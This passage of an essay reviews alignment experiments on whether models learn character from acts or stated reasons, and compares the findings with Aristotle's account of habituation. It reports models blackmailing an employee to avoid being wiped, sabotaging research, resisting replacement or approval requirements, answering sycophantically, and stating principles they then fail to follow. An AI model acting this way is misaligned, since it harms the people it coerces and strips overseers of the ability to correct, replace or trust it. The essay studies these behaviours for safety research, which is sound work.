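The comparison with people is strongest for Betley's control, in which models trained on the same code behaved very differently elsewhere when there was a good reason for the code. Models may even follow Bem's prediction more closely than people do, since having a choice made no difference to students' attitudes in the replication at 39 laboratories.

Where the prompt acts as a cue, habit is a better comparison, like that of moviegoers who eat even stale popcorn in a theater. But the theater brings back only the popcorn eating, while the prompt can make these models produce lies and threats that were never in the training data. That is more like a change of character, even though it lasts only as long as the cue is there.

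### Giving an honest reason for a cautious rule

A model might not learn a self-protecting character from needless referrals to a therapist if the training prompt gives an honest reason for them. In the earlier example of the woman who wanted help with an apology, three needless referrals raised the probability of a self-protecting character from 1 percent to 84 percent. Suppose the training prompt truthfully says that the law requires this service to suggest a professional in every conversation about family conflict. A caring character might then make the referral 90 percent of the time and a self-protecting one 95 percent, so three referrals would raise the probability of the self-protecting character from 1 percent to only 1.2 percent.

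The reason has to be one a caring character would act on. If the real reason is that the company fears lawsuits, a caring character might still help with the apology, and the referral would remain evidence of self-protection or obedience.

The closest evidence comes from Wichers and colleagues, who trained the model Gemma on conversations in which it agreed with a user's solution to a math problem. The solutions were always right, but the model learned to agree with wrong ones too. Most prompts that said the solution was correct reduced this tendency, while prompts that asked for praise mostly did not. The wording mattered a good deal, though. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

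Mild caution may also be easier to excuse than the behaviors in these experiments. Dubiński and colleagues suspect that inoculation works less well the more strongly pre-training has tied an act to bad character, and that tie is probably weaker for a needless referral than for sabotaging code.

But inoculation usually aims to get rid of a behavior, while a developer with a cautious rule wants the model to keep following it. If the reason appears only in training, the referrals may disappear when it is removed, as the bad medical advice did. The developer could keep the reason in the prompt after release, which would be safe if it had worked as an excuse. If it had worked as a cue, every conversation would contain the trigger for whatever defensiveness the model had learned. Tests should therefore look for defensiveness on other subjects both with and without the stated reason.

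The model could also give a reason in its reply. Marks and colleagues mention training a model to answer questions about its emotions by saying that the matter is unclear and that it was trained to give this answer. When referring a user to a professional, a model could likewise say that the service requires the suggestion, and then help with the apology anyway. The model would then learn to say the reason as part of its reply, so it would keep giving it after training ended.

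## Do models learn character from actions or from the reasons for them?

A developer can train a model on the right replies alone, or on replies that also explain why they are right. Similarly, Aristotle's readers disagree about whether Leo can become fair just by sharing or must also understand why sharing is fair ("the because").

The closest experiment on models comes from Anthropic, which wanted to stop its models from blackmailing people. In 2025 its researchers had placed AI models in fictional workplaces where misconduct would serve the models' goals. In one scenario, a model reading a company's email learns that the employee who is about to wipe the model is having an affair. *Teaching Claude why*, a short summary of the later work, reports that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96 percent of runs.

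### Ten thousand good examples

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to train misconduct out of Claude Sonnet 4. They measured it with three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Before the training, its average misconduct rate across the tests was 22 percent.

Researchers first had Claude respond to many scenarios and kept about 10,000 responses in which it turned down the unethical option. Training on these responses reduced misconduct only to 15 percent, although the scenarios closely resembled the tests.

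The researchers then generated new responses with an added instruction. The best version told Claude to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception, and object openly to unjust rules while leaving the final decision to humans. They again kept only responses in which Claude acted correctly, and deleted the instruction before training. These responses discussed the ethics of the choice at more length than the earlier ones, and training on them reduced misconduct to about 3 percent. The results were similar when every training set had 8,000 examples.

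In a third set, the user rather than the AI faced the dilemma, such as whether to get around a safety rule for a good purpose, and Claude gave advice. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid asks how far automated defenses should be able to act without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure, asks what caused an earlier blackout, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

| Training examples | Tokens (pieces of text) | Misconduct afterwards |
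|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Right act | 30 million | 15% |
| Right act with fuller ethical reasoning | 29 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice on a user's dilemma | 3 million | 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewrite | about 3 million | 19% |

On a broader automated assessment, the model trained on the advice also behaved better overall than models trained on scenarios like the tests. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and it almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the blackmail test. These scores offer limited reassurance, since Anthropic has since found concerning behavior by exploring new simulated workplaces.

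### What a stated reason adds

If training examples are evidence about the Assistant's character, including reasons might help. An AI that only feared getting caught would also refuse to blackmail someone, so the refusal alone doesn't show which of several possible characters is speaking.

| Character | Chance it refuses | Chance it then mentions the harm to the victim | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
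| Cares about people | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Fears getting caught | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Wants to seem good | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

The refusal alone favors the caring character over the fearful one by a ratio of only 1.06. Adding the reason raises the ratio to 6.3. But the reason doesn't distinguish the caring character from the one that wants to seem good, because both would give it.

### Better reasons or better examples

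The drop from 15 to 3 percent does not isolate the effect of reasons, because the simpler responses also included them. Kutasov and colleagues print one in which Claude refuses to sabotage a rival system because doing so would compromise its integrity. According to the full account, the researchers also generated new responses under the added instruction, which could have changed the tone, the plan and the values expressed as well as the reasoning. The short summary describes this step as rewriting responses to include ethical deliberation, which might have left everything else unchanged.

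The model also had less to learn from the simpler responses. Claude wrote them without help and already behaved well in most of the tests, so such responses were already likely. It wrote the better ones with an instruction that was then left out of training. Leaving out the instruction makes the model's general tendencies change more, which is the reverse of inoculation prompting. Kutasov and colleagues also report that putting an instruction to be ruthless before highly ethical responses during training reduced misconduct further. The reasons in a response are the same whichever instruction precedes it, so they can't be the source of this further reduction.

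The effect of the rewriting step supports the same conclusion. To make the advice set, Claude drafted each response under an instruction to follow the constitution, then revised it with the relevant section in view. Without the revision, the misconduct rate was 19 percent, barely below the starting rate. The drafts were already advice and presumably gave reasons, so giving reasons was not enough. Either the reasons had to be good ones or the responses had to be better in general. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, an informal report on training Gemini 3 Flash by a similar method, also identifies critique and rewriting as the stage that seemed to matter most.

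A cleaner experiment would hold the act, the length and the writer fixed, and vary only the reason. Researchers would train one copy of a model on refusals that cite the harm to the victim, another on the same refusals citing the risk of getting caught, and a third on an equally thoughtful passage about something irrelevant.

### Virtuous and subordinate models

Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) came fairly close to this in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, for which they wrote three constitutions. The "virtuous" one was based on modern versions of Aristotle's ethics and emphasized excellence, honesty, justice, autonomy and dignity. The "subordinate" one drew on Aristotle's account of the natural slave and emphasized obedience and acceptance of an assigned function. The "generic" one called for helpfulness and harmlessness.

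For each constitution, a model criticized and rewrote harmful answers to requests such as one for advice on stealing a grandfather's wallet. The researchers then trained copies of Mistral-7B on the results, mixed with ordinary helpful replies. They note that different ethical outlooks often lead to much the same refusal, for different reasons. Nothing in this training concerned power or shutdown. But when asked about 779 statements on topics such as gaining influence or escaping oversight, the virtuous models gave the most answers that the researchers considered dangerous in a very capable AI, and the subordinate models gave the fewest.

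The order reversed for misuse. Subordinate models, which defer to people and so are easier for bad people to use, were the most willing to help with weapons, harassment and other harmful requests, while virtuous models were about as safe as generic ones. Larger models showed the same contrast between virtuous and subordinate training in simulated workplaces, where an organization might plan to replace the AI or require approval for its actions.

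This is some evidence that the reasons behind an act affect what a model learns from it. It isn't proof, because an obedient critic may have let some harmful answers through, so the acts may have differed too. The title also overstates the results. The workplace score counted a model as resisting whether it asked for reconsideration or resorted to blackmail. A constitution that praises autonomy could also be expected to produce a model that seeks autonomy. Aristotle's virtues include justice and temperance, and a different list might have treated accepting legitimate oversight as part of them. Kutasov and colleagues' best instruction combined independent moral judgment with leaving final decisions to humans, and the resulting model did well on their tests.

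### A model reflects on its own character

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete method for giving a model a chosen character. The researchers wrote eleven constitutions of about ten first-person statements each, for characters including a loving assistant, a sarcastic one and a malicious saboteur. A larger model answered prompts in character, and the researchers trained three small models to prefer those answers to their own. Each trained model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it further on these.

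The reflections seemed to make the character more stable. In one test, the original model answered a question in its usual voice and the trained model then continued. A classifier used to identify the intended character scored 0.79 out of 1 for Llama 3.1 without the reflections and 0.95 with them. The models also became less likely to show opposite traits that no constitution had mentioned.

Reflection might help as Annas would expect, by drawing out what the separate answers have in common. But it was also extra training, and Maiya and colleagues did not compare it with an equal amount of further practice in character. Their tests mostly measured manner, and a model can keep up a loving tone without acting lovingly. The same method also instilled a malicious character, much as playing the lyre produces both good and bad players.

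### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also taught models the constitution through text other than chats. Claude wrote articles, podcast transcripts and other documents about it, along with fiction in which AIs behaved admirably. Some stories narrated the AI's thoughts as it set boundaries or stayed calm in a hard conversation. Training on a large set of these documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent in models that otherwise had only general chat training, though few if any of the stories concerned blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues say the inner monologues may have been unnecessary, since any stories about kind AIs might have worked.

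Models can learn to describe a character without reliably acting on it. After this training, models answered differently when asked what *Claude* thinks and what *they* think, and the gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4 was also more likely to sabotage research when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. DeepMind's team found that early versions of Gemini trained on documents could list the intended traits before they reliably showed them in conversation.

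The gains persisted through reinforcement learning. Anthropic took four versions of a smaller Claude model, prepared with different documents and examples, and trained them further with rewards for harmless behavior. The versions that behaved better before this training still behaved better than the others afterward. These conditions made the gains more likely to last, because the rewards encouraged the same kind of behavior as the documents.

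OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a less favorable result. Researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose well, which included the AIs' reasons for rejecting the alternative, and another on documents about AIs that chose badly. After reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding, with no safety training, the two models behaved about equally well on most realistic tests. The documents also differed in content from Anthropic's, so the reinforcement learning may not fully explain why the results differed.

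### Practice without supplied reasons

Other results make a stronger case for the mechanical reading. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) gave an OpenAI model realistic problems in fields such as law and education and rewarded it for traits like fairness and honesty. These problems made up only 5 percent of its reinforcement learning. The model beat an otherwise similar one on 44 of 53 independent tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9 percentage points higher. When the added problems came only from health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, including one for cheating on impossible coding tasks.

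This model wrote its own replies, and training selected among them by reward, without giving it any reasons to copy. However, the traits included openness about its reasoning, so a well-explained reply may have received a higher reward than one with no explanation.

Varied practice also seems to matter. Kutasov and colleagues added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools to training conversations about harmful requests. The tools were never useful, but conduct in the workplace tests improved faster. When DeepMind's team trained Gemini to ask for clarification of vague requests without enough variety in the training, it began asking even about "What is 1+1?". It had learned to ask for clarification without learning to judge when to do so.

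A model that assigns rewards may also score the right reply highly for the wrong reason. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) found that models that judge answers could match people's verdicts while relying on incorrect reasons if they were trained only on verdicts. Training them on human reasons as well made them more accurate.

### Reasons stated but not followed

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) show in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* how far a model's principles and conduct can diverge. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading ships, and trained a model on 190 million tokens about a charter with rules for distributing work fairly. They then gave it 8,192 practice assignments in which the fair crew was also the cheapest. When the fair crew was later not the cheapest, the model still chose it 90 percent of the time.

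Another copy of the model was trained with 164 of the practice assignments replaced by ones where the clerk picked the cheap crew over the fair one. This copy chose the fair crew only 13 percent of the time, yet in conversation it endorsed the charter about as readily as the first copy did. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, a model often reasoned with the charter's rules, sometimes word for word, and then picked the cheapest crew. It may have forgotten some of the rules rather than ignored them.

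Training a model to act differently can also change the reasons it gives. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models to break fairness norms, and the models began to justify their choices by self-interest instead of safety. This resembles Burnyeat's idea that a learner comes to see the point of an act by doing it, except that here the practice was bad. But the models may have learned only which excuses usually go with such conduct in human writing.

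In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) suspect that much of models' moral reasoning is borrowed in this way. They scored over 600 answers from 13 models on Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. About 86 percent fell in the top two stages, where reasoning rests on abstract principles, compared with about 20 percent for people. Some models gave high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers placed at a lower stage. This mismatch is hard to interpret because Kohlberg classified people by their reasoning and allowed that two people at the same stage might choose opposite acts.

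### How far this resembles habituation

Some of these results fit Aristotle's complaint about people who only philosophize about virtue. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's rules out of the practice assignments. The largest model followed those rules only 53 percent of the time after reading about them at length, compared with 19 percent without the reading. Removing worked examples of the two rules from the documents made the reading less effective.

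The order of instruction is different, though. On Burnyeat's reading, Leo shares for years before anyone can usefully explain fairness to him, whereas Anthropic's documents present the constitution to the model before it has practiced anything as an assistant.

The success of the advice set is more surprising from Aristotle's point of view, because Claude learned to resist temptation by advising other people rather than by abstaining, and someone who lacks self-control can still give excellent advice. One explanation is that Claude had no strong appetite to overcome. Kutasov and colleagues think it blackmailed people because its safety training had left a gap, which it filled by continuing the scene as a dramatic story about an AI. If so, it mostly needed to learn what its character would do in such situations. The 164 ship assignments suggest that good reasons may be much less effective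 once training has rewarded the opposite conduct, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their method would prevent cheating in training that rewards it.

Aristotle treated pleasure in an act as a sign of character, but none of these experiments measured anything like it. A training reward is a poor counterpart to pleasure because the model normally never encounters it. Training on stories about a contented AI may only teach a model to describe contentment.

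After training on the advice set, Claude considered blackmail first among five options, then argued against it and rejected it. This could be what Aristotle called self-control, but Claude may have considered blackmail without wanting it. Zare cites an experiment in which changing the internal activity associated with emotions changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed people. Researchers could use this activity to check whether a well-behaved model is still inclined toward blackmail. They would learn how the model made its choice, but not whether it felt anything.

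### Testing whether a model acts for its reasons

If a model acts for a reason, its conduct should change when the facts behind that reason change. In the same response, Claude accepted being wiped partly because the company's leaders had properly approved it. Researchers could rerun the scenario with an employee acting without permission. If approval mattered to Claude, it should now alert the leaders, and still not blackmail anyone. Details that its reason doesn't mention should make no difference. Before the new training, Claude Sonnet 4 failed a test of this kind because its conduct changed with the AI's name.

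Another useful test is to raise the price of an act. Baines and colleagues made the fair crew more and more expensive. The model whose practice assignments had never set fairness against price kept choosing that crew, while the one that had seen 164 cheap choices stopped choosing it as the premium grew. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) similarly proposes testing whether an AI's dispositions last when its incentives or partners change. But a rigid habit would pass such a test too, so models must also be tested in cases where the reason for the act no longer applies.

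Researchers could also interfere with the reasoning. If a model behaves well only after writing out a moral argument, the argument may be acting as a prompt the model gives itself. Researchers could test this by making the model act at once, the equivalent of the sudden alarm in Aristotle's account of courage. If it still behaves well, the written argument may have had no effect, or the model may have absorbed the reason so thoroughly that it no longer needs to write it down. To tell these apart, researchers would have to find the internal activity that represents, say, the harm to the blackmailed employee, suppress it, and see whether the model still refuses.
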